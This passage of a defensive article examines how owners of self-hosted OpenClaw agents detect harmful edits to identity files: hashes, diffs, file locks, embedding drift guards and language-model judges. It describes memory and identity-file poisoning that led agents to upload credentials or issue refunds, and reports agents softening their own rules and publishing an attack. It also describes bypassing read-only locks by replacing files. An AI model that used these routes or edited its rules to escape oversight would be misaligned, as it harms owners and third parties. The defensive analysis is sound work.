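Both methods look for a minority of memories that don't fit with the rest. That works for an attack, but the memories in Tallam's first experiment all came from users with the same legitimate preference, so none would have stood out. For gradual change, removing everything from a particular period may work better. OpenClaw's *Provenance* describes a command that deletes what an agent learned from chosen sessions. The command doesn't reliably catch paraphrases, text the agent wrote directly into its files, or copies in other agents' memories, so the owner has to look for those separately.

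### What the owner loses by finding out late

A rollback restores only the owner's files. Restoring an old SOUL.md won't recall an email, reverse a payment or, in MJ Rathbun's case, make people forget an attack they have read. Other agents may also have stored what the agent published, and their owners have no reason to roll those agents back.

The value of early detection therefore depends on what the agent can do between a bad edit and its discovery. If an agent only drafts text for its owner to approve and keeps little memory, a bad edit results in a few poor drafts, and rolling it back loses almost nothing. Version history is nearly sufficient for such an agent, and an alarm system would mostly add interruptions.

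Finding a bad edit late does more damage when an agent sends 20 messages a day without approval. Suppose the edit causes 1 message in 100 to do real harm. If the owner finds it after 5 days, the agent has sent about one harmful message, but after 60 days it has sent about 12. Rolling back after 60 days also discards two months of memories instead of five days' worth. By then, harmful memories have had time to accumulate past the point where repair works, and a platform that keeps versions for 30 days may no longer have the one the owner needs.

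Owners can reduce this problem without inspecting any edits by requiring approval for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and public posts. The agent can still rewrite its self-description, and most of what it does under a bad version can be undone. But the requirement has to be in software that the agent cannot change, not in SOUL.md.

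## The case for checking every edit against an approved baseline

An owner can treat the self-description as administrators treat a server's password file, without waiting to see a bad edit's effects. The owner approves one text as the baseline, and software reports, reverses or holds any change from it until the owner accepts the new version.

Comparing an agent's self-description with an approved baseline catches every change to the text by the next check, and the software doesn't have to understand the edit. If the baseline stays fixed, small edits also add up to a visible difference. SentinelOne's *ClawSec*, which announces a set of security add-ons for OpenClaw, lists "silent configuration drift" among the common failures of agents and attributes it to a lack of continuous checking. SentinelOne has a product to promote, but MJ Rathbun's operator did have this problem and couldn't say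 when two rules had appeared.

Experiments also show that edits to these files can make an agent more likely to do harm. Wang and colleagues gave a live OpenClaw agent 12 chances to do harm, such as uploading its owner's credentials or refunding customers without review. Averaged over four models, the agent did the harmful thing without asking in 24.6 per cent of cases when its files were untouched, and in 64.3 per cent when its identity files (SOUL.md, AGENTS.md, USER.md and IDENTITY.md) were attacked. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted best, but its rate still rose from 10.0 to 33.1 per cent. The figures under attack include attempts in which the agent refused to make the edit. When the researchers put the altered text in place themselves, harm followed in 61 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Because the attacks covered all four files, the results are not limited to the self-description.

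### From hashes to line diffs

Suppose an owner approves a three-line self-description, then compares it with the current file a week later and gets this diff. A minus marks a removed line and a plus marks an added one.

```
- Ask the owner before you send any payment to a new account.
+ Ask the owner before you send any large payment to a new account.
- Keep answers short.
+ Be brief when you reply.
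  Never post the owner's files in public.
+ Treat messages in the team inbox as coming from the owner.
```

The first edit lets the agent make small payments to strangers without asking. The second changes nothing that matters. The third is fine if only the owner can write to the team inbox, and dangerous otherwise.

A hash comparison would give the same result for this diff as for a single added space or a complete rewrite. Hashing is still useful as a trigger, because it takes almost no compute and the software can produce a diff whenever the hashes differ.

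The line diff shows the owner every change but doesn't rank them by importance. The added word "large" is easy to miss in an otherwise familiar line, while the harmless rewording of the second rule looks like a complete replacement. Moving a paragraph would add more lines to the diff without changing any rule.

### MicroVerse and structured diffs

A structured diff tries to pair old lines with new ones, so that a reworded rule counts as one revision instead of a deletion and an addition. Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used one in *MICROVERSE* to track how simulated agents rewrote their own profiles.

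The program pairs two lines only if they pass two tests. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two lines combined, must be at least 0.8. Their sequence similarity, which measures how much of the text matches in the same order, must be at least 0.85. Changing "kill" to "kill or harm" in one agent's rule gave a Jaccard score of 0.846 and passed both tests, so the program recorded one modified rule. A rule against betraying "someone who trusted me" and one against lying to "someone who trusted me" scored 0.70 and stayed separate, which seems right, since these are different promises.

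The same thresholds are less helpful on the invented diff because they make the harmless edit look bigger than the harmful one. The two payment lines share 12 of 13 distinct words, for a Jaccard score of 0.92, and their sequence similarity is about 0.95, so the program would record the harmful edit as a single revised line. In the harmless edit, "Keep answers short" and "Be brief when you reply" have no words in common, so they would count as one rule removed and another added.

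Reversing a rule can look just as minor. Deleting "not" from a rule of *n* different words leaves *n* − 1 of them, so the Jaccard score is (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is at least 0.8 for any rule with five or more different words. The program would still record the revision, but only as one change. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a cosmetic addition counts the same as the reversal of a core commitment.

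The simulation, MicroVerse, put 25 agents in a desert without enough water for all of them. Each agent had a fixed profile listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, along with an editable copy that started identical. Once an agent had stored enough memories that it rated as important, it received both profiles and a selection of those memories, and could revise the editable copy. The fixed profile served as the baseline, but no owner accepted or rejected the edits.

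Over nine pilot runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. Ng and colleagues read them and found that 27 (24 per cent) concerned self-deception, more than any other subject. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The instructions never mention self-deception, but agents are asked to consider whether experience has changed them, which may invite this kind of confession. Most owners would probably accept such a line, so an alarm at every addition would have produced many false positives.

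The runs also show why a raw count of new lines is a poor measure of change. In one run, the seven agents with ruthless personas gained nine boundaries overall, but after the researchers merged close paraphrases and sorted the rest by subject, the net gain in rules protecting other people was one. The raw count could be mistaken for a sign that the agents were becoming kinder.

How many edits need review depends partly on how often the software prompts the agent to reconsider itself. In a separate set of shorter runs, five of the 25 agents revised their profiles at a memory threshold of 40, but only one did at 150. Each threshold had only one run, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

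MicroVerse has other limits as a test of structured diffs. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the same 25 characters appeared in every run. The sorting by subject relied on keywords and one person's corrections. The line matching misses paraphrases in different words, as with the two rules about brevity. The comparison also took place after the runs ended, so it was never tested as an alarm.

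Ng and colleagues warn that an agent's stated identity, its behaviour and the underlying model's preferences can differ. The simulated world doesn't enforce the rules an agent adopts, so the agent can break them. Hale, a simulated water trader, revised its profile five times in one run and came to describe itself as "capable of self-deception". It never completed a trade. A diff of the profile captures Hale's account of its own development well, but the researchers would need separate tests to learn whether the revisions predicted its behaviour.

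### Fixed lines and open lines

If an owner marks in advance which lines matter, the software doesn't have to infer this from the wording. OpenSkillIndex's *EvoClaw* documents an OpenClaw add-on that puts a tag at the end of every line in SOUL.md. The agent may never change a line tagged CORE, and may change a line tagged MUTABLE only through a written proposal that cites the experiences behind it. A script saves a snapshot of the file before each edit and checks the new version against it afterwards. If the check fails, the agent has to restore the old text and alert the owner.

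If the payment rule in the invented diff were tagged CORE and the line about brevity were tagged MUTABLE, the check would reject the addition of "large" and allow the new wording about brevity. It would also allow the line about the team inbox, because the agent can add any line it tags MUTABLE, even one that changes the effect of a CORE rule. With that line added, anyone who can write to the inbox could give the owner's permission for a payment.

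EvoClaw's default setting is also permissive. It applies every valid proposal to a MUTABLE line automatically and tells the owner afterwards, although owners can choose to approve each one instead. Its instructions encourage proposals by telling an agent that has reflected five times without making one to ask itself whether it is being "too timid". Because the agent runs the checking scripts itself, it could skip them if it were following an attacker's instructions.

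### Putting the old text back

Soul Guardian, one of the ClawSec add-ons, runs the comparison in a separate script and can reverse a change without waiting for the owner. Tessl's *soul-guardian*, a copy of the documentation in the project's repository, gives this default policy.

| File | Response to a change |
|---|---|
| SOUL.md, AGENTS.md | Restore the approved text and alert the owner |
| USER.md, IDENTITY.md, TOOLS.md, HEARTBEAT.md, MEMORY.md | Alert the owner |
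| Daily notes | Ignore |

At set-up, the script stores approved copies of the files and their hashes. If SOUL.md's hash has changed at a later check, the script saves a diff, restores the approved text and prints an alert. An owner who wants to keep an edit runs a command to approve it. All three edits in the invented diff, including the harmless one, would be gone until the owner approved them. OpenClaw's stock template contains text inviting the agent to rewrite the file, so the agent would keep making edits and the script would keep undoing them.

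This method depends on a clean, up-to-date baseline. *soul-guardian*, the add-on's page in OpenClaw's registry, ClawHub, warns that the script will restore malicious text if the approved copy contains it. The script can also overwrite an intentional edit that the owner forgot to approve, according to a security review on ClawHub.

The recommended set-up also has a weakness, because it relies on the agent to run the check and pass any alert on to the owner. An agent under an attacker's influence might do neither. The check is added to HEARTBEAT.md, a list of tasks the agent carries out whenever it wakes on schedule. OpenSkillIndex gives OpenClaw's default interval between wake-ups as 30 minutes, so a new session could load a bad SOUL.md before the next check. Soul Guardian can avoid both problems by running continuously outside the agent and checking every 30 seconds. Its developers also advise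 moving the approved copies out of the agent's workspace, where they are stored by default, because the script offers no protection against someone who controls both the workspace and the copies.

### Approval before writing

Mirascope's *Soulguard*, a different tool despite the similar name, blocks the edit before it takes effect. It makes SOUL.md read-only and assigns it to a separate user account, so the operating system blocks the agent from writing to it. The agent edits a second copy instead. The owner reads a diff between the two and applies the change with administrator rights, supplying a hash of the version they read. If the agent changes its copy after the owner reads it, the hash won't match and the change isn't applied.

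This is the strongest protection of the six, because a bad edit never reaches a session without the owner's consent. But the owner still has to notice the word "large" and know who can write to the team inbox. After dozens of proposals, the owner may also stop reading carefully.

Mirascope warns that the lock offers no protection if the agent can act as the computer's administrator. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, by Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), points to another gap in file permissions. On Linux, a program that can write to a folder can usually delete a read-only file there and put a new one in its place. Agents need to create files in their workspaces, so an owner who relies on read-only files should test whether the agent can replace SOUL.md this way.

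### Asking the agent to guard its own files

A simpler way to require approval is to write the requirement into the agent's instructions. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a passage to AGENTS.md that told the agent to show the owner the proposed text and wait for approval before making any change that could affect its future behaviour. The agent was also told to take special care with email addresses, web addresses and anything it would later do automatically.

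The researchers then sent two matched sets of requests, one for the malicious edits from their main experiment and one for legitimate edits, such as recording a refund policy or a contact's details. They compared the workspace before and after to see which edits the agent had made. The table gives the percentage of edits accepted.

| Model | Malicious, no guard | Malicious, with guard | Legitimate, no guard | Legitimate, with guard |
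|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6 | 16.8 | 100 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5 | 0.0 | 100 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4 | 3.2 | 100 | 10.0 |
| Average | 87.0 | 5.0 | 100 | 6.2 |

The guard barely distinguished malicious edits from legitimate ones and stopped nearly all of both. On average, the agents accepted 5.0 per cent of malicious edits and 6.2 per cent of legitimate ones. Sonnet 4.5 accepted slightly more of the malicious edits. Opus 4.6 did a little better, accepting about three legitimate edits for every malicious one, but it was already more selective than the other models before the guard was added.

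Wang and colleagues conclude that the guard effectively freezes the agent's ability to learn, which may be too harsh. The agent was instructed to propose a change and wait, but the paper describes no later step in which an owner answered. Legitimate edits held for approval therefore counted as blocked, even though a real owner might have approved them soon after. The experiment shows how much the guard would leave for the owner to decide, but not how much learning would be lost after those decisions. The results also combine edits to memory with edits to identity files, and an owner might accept waiting for approval on one but not the other.

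The guard was also only an instruction, and Sonnet 4.5 still made about one in six of the malicious edits. A file permission would have stopped those, but it wouldn't have distinguished good edits from bad any better.

Chen and colleagues explain that a rule must allow both of two edits or block both if they match in everything the rule can observe. This might include which user account made the edit, which file it affected and whether it added or deleted text. A sentence that an attacker tricks the agent into adding often matches a useful lesson in all these respects, so the rule can't block one and allow the other.

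Their tests on Linux support this. They tried several ways of locking an agent's MEMORY.md, including read-only permissions and stricter controls built into the operating system. Some controls left another way to change the file, and those that stopped all the operations they tried also blocked the matching legitimate update. They suggest adding a way to separate legitimate edits from unwanted ones, such as a trusted program that makes updates for the agent or a set time for updates. Soulguard's approval step is similar, with the owner as the trusted party.

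### Locking values and leaving preferences open

Defenders of baselines can reply that an owner can choose which parts to lock. An agent's values should rarely change, so requiring approval for every edit to them adds little work, and the agent can still edit its notes and preferences without approval. By default, Soulguard requires approval for edits to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. It lets the agent edit its memory freely and keeps a history so that those edits can be undone. Mirascope argues that requiring approval for every memory update "would impair the agent".

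The amount of routine writing to an agent's own files supports this division. Chen and colleagues ran 60 ordinary sessions with no attack, covering coding, research, system administration and general assistance. In 32 of them, the agent changed its own memory, instructions or settings, so an alarm covering all of these files would have gone off in more than half the sessions. The researchers chose the tasks for variety, so the share among real users could be quite different.

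Some designers also support the idea. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that critical safety rules belong outside anything the agent can modify, much as a computer's hardware stops programs from overwriting protected memory. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) describes an agent whose identity hash leaves out the facts the agent learns, so learning never changes the hash.

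There is little evidence from actual use. In *Who Watches the Agent That Rewrites Itself?*, The Nexus Guard, an AI agent, describes about a month under such a division. It updates its memory and plans freely but shows its operator an exact diff before changing its values, voice or boundaries. One approved change added a principle of verifying before claiming, after the agent had caught itself describing file changes without reading the file. The agent reports that the arrangement works, but this is one agent's account of itself, in a post that also promotes its identity software.

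If M-CARE's reconstruction of Hazel_OC's case is right, locking the value "Be helpful and accurate" would have kept accuracy in the file while the agent experimented with its tone. Ricky could have ignored most of the edits and still been alerted to the one that removed accuracy.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues gives the strongest reason for doubt. In one condition, they left the identity files alone and planted false information in the agent's memory or in the conversation. The rate of harmful actions averaged 74.4 per cent, higher than when they attacked the identity files. In one case, the agent stored a false note that its owner regularly issued batches of refunds. When a later message asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent paid the refunds without checking. As in Tallam's experiment, comparing SOUL.md with its baseline would have shown no difference.

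Good rules in a protected file would help somewhat. With Sonnet 4.5, the researchers added safety principles to AGENTS.md, including one that required the agent to confirm before acting on outside systems. The success rate of attacks through memory and conversation fell from 89.2 to 55.0 per cent. A checklist that the agent loaded at the start of each session and applied before consequential actions brought it to 17.5 per cent. An owner who locks the values but leaves memory open therefore still needs some check on what the agent does.

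It is also hard to tell which text counts as a preference. In another attack, the researchers had the agent record a web address in USER.md as its owner's backup location. When later asked to back up its settings, the agent uploaded its credentials there. The address looks like an ordinary preference, but it determined who received the owner's passwords. OpenClaw's stock instructions let the agent update USER.md without asking, while Soul Guardian sends an alert when the file changes and Soulguard locks it.

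## The case for measuring change in meaning with embeddings

A line diff shows the change from "Keep answers short" to "Be brief when you reply" as a new rule. A good embedding model should place the two lines close together. If a program could measure changes in a self-description's meaning, an agent could reword its file freely, and the owner would get an alert only when the meaning changed.

### From text to distance

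The vector that an embedding model makes from a text usually has several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Developers train the model, a neural network, on large sets of text pairs, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. To compare two texts, a program usually takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors *a* and *b*:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

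Here |a| is the length of vector a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Embedding distance is usually 1 minus the cosine. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the distance is 0.04.

### What a distance offers the owner

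Embedding distance is most attractive when an agent edits its file often. With Hazel_OC, a script that stored each version's distance from the first would have let Ricky check one curve instead of 23 diffs, and a jump in the curve would have shown him which edit to read.

The calculation is also fast enough to run on every edit. One detector described below compares a text with 60 examples in about 0.16 seconds on an ordinary processor. It needs only the text, so it works for agents that run on closed models such as Claude. Persona vectors, which track traits inside the model, require access to its weights.

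Owners can also use embedding distance to compare an agent's answers, where a diff is useless because the wording differs every time. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) argues that human raters are slow to notice when an agent stops sounding like itself, and that owners need an earlier signal computed from the agent's outputs.

### Choosing what to compare

The simplest design embeds the whole file and compares it with the approved version, but a small edit can barely change the result. For simplicity, suppose that a file's vector is the sum of its lines' vectors, that these all have the same length, and that the vectors of different lines are orthogonal. Replacing *k* of *n* lines then gives a cosine of (*n* − *k*)/*n*. Replacing one line in a file of 50 gives 0.98, and an alarm set to trigger below 0.60 would do so only after the agent had replaced more than 20 lines. Real lines share a subject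 and a style, so the cosine would probably be even higher.

Comparing single lines or sections avoids this. Ng and colleagues gave their simulated agents profiles with separate headings, such as values and goals, and a program could measure each section separately. They also saved each profile at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent had revised it. A distance curve would need the same regular timing.

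Another option is to compare the text with example sentences of good and bad conduct, rather than with an approved version. This can show which kind of bad conduct a new line resembles, whereas distance from the approved version shows only that the meaning has changed. But somebody has to write the examples, and the examples may not cover the next problem.

The threshold is hard to choose because embedding models use different parts of the similarity scale. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) found that when people considered two sentences unrelated, most models gave them a similarity between 0.2 and 0.8. The E5 models gave such pairs 0.6 to 1, so an alarm set to go off below 0.60 would hardly ever do so with an E5 model. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reviewed the code of nine real checks based on cosine similarity and found that developers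 had set thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95.

A program can also wait for repeated low scores before raising an alarm, though this delays detection. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) simulated a stability index with twelve parts, including the cosine similarity of an agent's outputs over time. The alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. Similarity has a weight of only one tenth, so if it fell from 1 to 0 while every other part stayed at 1, the index would be 0.90 and the alarm would not go off.

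### Nautilus Compass

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a detector that uses example sentences. The detector is an add-on for Claude Code and other coding agents, meant to catch an agent that forgets a user's rules or repeats mistakes the user has already pointed out. However, it scores the user's prompts, not the agent's self-description or replies.

This limits what Compass can detect. A user who asks the agent to put a password in the code may trigger an alarm even if the agent would have refused. If an attacker has added a bad rule to SOUL.md and the user types "deploy the new version", that message gets the same score as it did before the attack. The results therefore show how well examples can sort short texts, and an owner would have to adapt the method for a self-description.

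Compass embeds the prompt and finds the three most similar examples of good conduct and the three most similar examples of bad conduct. The score is

score = mean similarity to the 3 nearest good examples − mean similarity to the 3 nearest bad examples

Each example also has a weight in the mean, and this weight starts at 1. Suppose the nearest good examples have cosines of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46, and the nearest bad ones have cosines of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. The score is the good mean minus the bad mean, or 0.48 − 0.52 = −0.04. This prompt would trigger an alarm, because Compass raises one when the score is below −0.032 or when any single bad example reaches a cosine of 0.538.

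Wang tested the detector on 100 invented prompts, half acceptable and half bad, and reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad prompt gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate acceptable prompts as more suspicious than bad ones. The table shows the effect of each successive change to the design.

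| Design | AUC | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Examples written as abstract maxims | 0.51 | 55% |
| Examples rewritten as task-like sentences | 0.79 | 74% |
| Three nearest examples instead of the average of all | 0.79 | 74% |
| A multilingual embedding model | 0.84 | 77% |
| Ten more bad examples, based on the detector's errors | 0.92 | 84% |

The largest gain came from rewriting maxims like "simplicity over cleverness" as concrete actions, such as checking a deployment by loading the live page. Wang's explanation is that the examples have to match the grammar of the text they are compared with. If so, examples for checking SOUL.md should probably be short commands, because most of its lines are.

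The final 0.92 is inflated, as Wang acknowledges, because the ten extra examples came from errors on the same 100 prompts. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, 0.83, for prompts from real Claude Code sessions labelled by Google's Gemini Flash. But the section describing that test contains no result, only a note that the numbers will follow. Nautilus Platform's *nautilus-compass*, the project's download page, repeats the 0.83 without further detail. The test also leaves out every prompt that Gemini labelled neutral, although neutral prompts may well be the most common kind in real use.

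Neither source gives a false positive rate at the chosen thresholds. The best accuracy was 84 per cent, or 16 errors in 100 prompts, with a threshold chosen on those same prompts. If half of those errors were false positives, Compass flagged 8 of the 50 acceptable prompts, or 16 per cent. At that rate, someone who sends 50 acceptable prompts a day would get about eight false positives. In a separate experiment, Compass flagged 19 of 20 bad prompts, but that experiment included no acceptable prompts, so it could not measure false positives.

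One of Compass's two features for reducing false alarms is a filter that skips messages inserted by the software around the agent, such as task notifications, because technical words in them often resemble the bad examples. Wang estimates that the filter removed about 80 per cent of false alarms in the developer's own sessions.

The other feature is a feedback loop in which the user marks each alarm as right or wrong. Compass multiplies the weight of the bad example that triggered the alarm by 1.1 if the alarm was right and by 0.7 if it was wrong, so two false alarms cut a weight of 1 to 0.49. It also adds the prompt to the bad or good examples accordingly. The new set of examples replaces the old one only if it raises the AUC on the evaluation prompts by more than 0.005, which guards against careless labels but favors examples that suit those prompts.

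The alert goes into the agent's prompt, not to a separate reviewer. Across six models from different companies, it raised the average score for safe behavior only from 0.83 to 0.84, a difference that could easily be chance, though resistance to inventing past agreements improved from 0.80 to 0.87. To detect changes to a self-description, an owner would need to receive the alert personally.

### Tracking what an agent says about itself

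In *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) come closer to measuring a self-description. They repeatedly asked an agent running on GPT-4o mini to describe itself, embedded each answer, and measured its distance from the original description. They define an agent's identity as the attributes that stay within a fixed distance of each other every time they are tested.

In their first experiment, the distance stayed low for about ten turns, jumped at around turn 11 and then settled at a higher level. With tools enabled, it rose and fell more sharply. The overall curve didn't show that some attributes changed more than others. By turn 6, the agent's descriptions of its role, version and confidence threshold had changed a good deal, while its main directive and catchphrase had barely changed. An owner would care much more about a change of directive than a change of version number, which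 is a good reason to measure attributes separately.

The summary scores are less useful. The identifiability score is the share of answers that fall within a fixed distance of the expected name and role. It was 0 in all five experiments, so an alarm based on it would have gone off at every check. Perrier and Bennett say this does not mean the agent had no identity at all, and they suggest a looser measure.

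Their persistence score has a different problem. It measures the distance between each session's self-description and the next, then divides it by the largest distance between any two sessions. With two sessions, as in their memory experiment, these distances are the same, so the score is 1 if the descriptions are identical and almost 0 for any noticeable change, whether a reworded sentence or a new set of values.

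A good score didn't guarantee good work either. In the memory experiment, the agent scored perfectly on persistence with and without stored notes, but its plans were worse with the notes. Perrier and Bennett also warn that embedding distance may miss contradictions.

### Rules that change direction

Consider an approved line and two possible replacements:

```
Approved:   Ask the owner before you delete any file.
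Reversal:   Never ask the owner before you delete any file.
Rewording:  Check with the person who runs you first if something
            is going to be erased.
```

The reversal keeps all eight of the approved line's words and adds one, for a Jaccard similarity of 8/9, or 0.89. The rewording shares only "the" and "you" with the approved line, out of 21 distinct words, for a similarity of 2/21, or 0.10. If an embedding model is sensitive to wording as well as meaning, it may well rate the dangerous reversal as closer to the approved line than the harmless rewording is.

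Frias found this pattern in short software and clinical instructions. Reversals had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for faithful rewordings. Frias embedded 20 originals with nine model configurations, and in all 180 comparisons the reversal moved the vector less than the rewording did. This is partly because people usually negate a sentence by adding a word but restate it by replacing most of the words.

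Frias also audited a drift guard from a working system. The guard checked whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same thing, and raised an alarm when the cosine similarity fell below 0.60. It raised no alarms on 56 edits that broke the meaning or on 15 harmless rewordings. The lowest cosine among the 56 was 0.832. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug", in a rule about patients with chest tightness, gave 0.9608.

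Even with the threshold tuned on the test data, the average of the method's accuracy on harmful edits and its accuracy on harmless ones never exceeded 58 per cent, so a stricter threshold would not have made the method reliable. The AUCs below show how well the distance separated each kind of harmful edit from harmless rewordings. Frias wrote the first set with knowledge of the project, and a separate AI session without access to the code or the earlier texts wrote the second.

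| Kind of edit | AUC, first set | AUC, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Negation | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.48 | 0.47 |

All of these are below chance. The worst rows are also the most relevant to a self-description, because an agent that edits its rules to reduce interruptions is more likely to soften a rule than to reverse it. For example, adding "large" to the rule about payments to new accounts softens it.

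The audit is small. It covers one deployed system, one person labelled the pairs, and the second set has only ten harmless rewordings, so the AUCs for individual kinds of edit are rough. The guard missed all 56 edits, which is harder to explain by chance, though a guard with a different model and threshold would have caught some.

Cao found a milder problem when testing whether embedding models place a sentence closer to a near-paraphrase or to a negation generated by a program. Averaged over eight modern models, the near-paraphrase was closer in 77 per cent of cases. But for "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", eight of nine models placed the negation closer than the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and the ninth gave a tie. Cao's paraphrases probably kept more of the original words than Frias's, which would explain much of the difference between the two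 studies.

This weakness also appears in models that match text with audio. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that these models placed a negated query at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase. Their vectors captured which sounds the query mentioned better than which one it ruled out.

*The Proxy Presumption* (2026) describes the general mistake of taking a convenient geometric property, usually cosine similarity, and naming it after what the researcher wants to measure. Calling 1 minus the cosine similarity "drift" is an example, unless somebody has checked that this value rises when an agent's rules get worse.

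### Smaller units and trained classifiers

Defenders of embeddings can answer that an owner should compare single lines instead of whole files, which keeps a long file from masking a small edit. But the guard that missed all 56 edits was already comparing single instructions, so this doesn't solve the problem of reversed rules.

Embedding vectors contain information that distinguishes a reversal from a paraphrase, but plain cosine similarity makes poor use of it. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal amounts of shared wording, the two strongest models separated them with AUCs from 0.79 to 0.90. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in models that match text with images, adding "not" to a phrase moved its vector in a fairly consistent direction, by 31 per cent of the vector's length. A classifier trained to detect that direction could therefore identify a negation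 that overall similarity obscures.

Training helps on the benchmarks. Cao used 1,000 training examples to give more weight to the vector entries that best separated paraphrases from negations, without changing the model. Accuracy on a harder test with three options rose from 59 to 75 per cent.

Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, retrained a model on about 248,000 examples of negated and hedged sentences. The model's similarity score for "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. Its score on ranking documents for queries that differ by a negation rose from 8 to 41 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Its score on ordinary document retrieval fell from 43 to 36, but an owner who uses it only to check rules might not mind.

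However, that training could make a softened rule in a self-description even harder to detect, and weakened obligations were already the worst case for Frias's guard. Truong and colleagues taught the model to place a hedged sentence, such as "I will probably go to school", close to the plain one. This is sensible for general text, since "will probably" is closer in meaning to "will" than "will not" is.

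Fixes that rely on trained models may also fail on new writing. Frias fitted a classifier that used both the cosine and the share of common words, and had predicted that it would work. It reached 75 per cent balanced accuracy on the first set of edits but only 53 per cent on the separately written set, where 50 is chance. A different kind of model, which takes both texts together as input and predicts whether one contradicts the other, did no better on the second set, with its AUC falling from 0.83 to 0.53. An owner who tests a classifier only on edits they wrote themselves could easily overestimate how well it will work on edits written by others.

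Given these results, a large distance is better treated as a reason to read the edit than as proof of a problem. *Recursive Governance* (2026) treats shifts in the embeddings of an agent's written reasoning this way. Edits with small distances still need to be read. If an owner sorts 200 edits from largest to smallest embedding distance and reads until they run out of time, they may not reach a change from "must ask" to "should ask", which will probably be near the bottom of the list.

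## The case for having a language model judge each change

An owner who compares two versions of an agent's self-description can see that changing "must ask" to "should ask" gives the agent a choice. A language model can usually detect this too, and it can check every edit as soon as the agent makes it. A good judge would flag the softened rule for the owner and let harmless rewordings through.

The effect of an edit often depends on other lines in the file, which a language model judge can read together with the edit. The invented line about the team inbox is dangerous because of the separate rule on payments, and neither a line diff nor an embedding distance connects the two. A judge can also explain its decision by quoting both lines and describing what the agent may now do. An owner can check that explanation in a few seconds, even without trusting the judge, whereas an owner given only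 an embedding distance of 0.07 still has to work out what changed.

### One audit, step by step

Some systems that rewrite an agent's instructions already have a model review each edit. An audit of a self-description could combine parts of these systems.

1. Software collects the approved baseline, the current text, the diff between them and the cause the agent gave for its edit, with any message the agent cites. In *Sports Agent* (2026), which describes a self-revising data-analysis agent, an independent model checks whether the evidence supports each edit.
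2. Fixed rules run before the judge does. A change to a locked line, for example, goes straight to the owner. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a prompt-rewriting system in which a mechanical rejection always overrides the judge's approval.
3. The judge answers three questions. Does the new text permit something the baseline forbids? Does it weaken a limit or a duty to ask? Does it alter a value? *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) suggests a good test for all three, which is whether the change can influence a protected action.
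4. For each question the judge quotes the old and new lines, explains its reasoning, and then answers yes, no or unclear.
5. Software confirms that the quoted lines exist. If every answer is no, the edit stands. Otherwise the old text stays in force while the owner decides.

The judge should receive the self-description as material to inspect, not as instructions to follow. Otherwise a line such as "approve all later edits" could influence the judge as well as the agent.

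The software also needs a rule for missing or garbled verdicts. In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026), a review without a valid reply never blocks an edit, but that system reruns tasks afterward to see whether its edits helped. A self-description audit with no later test should send such cases to the owner. An early version of Wahi's system replaced unreadable output with a middling score and then promoted a prompt that had lost its entire scoring rubric, because the middling scores happened to be closer to the human average.

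### Judging the latest edit or the whole change

Suppose an agent edits one rule twice.

```
Approved:  Ask the owner before you send any document outside the company.
Edit 1:    Ask the owner before you send any document outside the company,
           unless the recipient has had one before.
Edit 2:    Ask the owner before you send a document to a new outside recipient.
```

The agent gives "shorter wording" as the reason for the second edit. A judge that sees only that edit should pass it, because someone who has received a document before is not a new recipient. A judge that compares the current line with the approved line should answer yes to the second question. It would quote both lines and explain that a client who once received a price list could now receive the payroll without the owner's consent. The owner might accept the change or restore the old rule.

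The judge could have caught this at the first edit, and it can still catch it at any later one by comparing the new version with the baseline. But the baseline must change only when the owner approves a new version. If the software updated the baseline after every edit the judge passed, an unwanted edit that the judge missed would become part of the standard for judging the next one.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, found a related problem in agents that answer questions from their own earlier notes. A gate that checked new notes for consistency with existing ones favored false notes when these were already in the majority. Labels giving each note's source helped only when they correlated with whether the notes were true. The experiment concerned facts, but the same caution applies to the cause an agent states for its edit.

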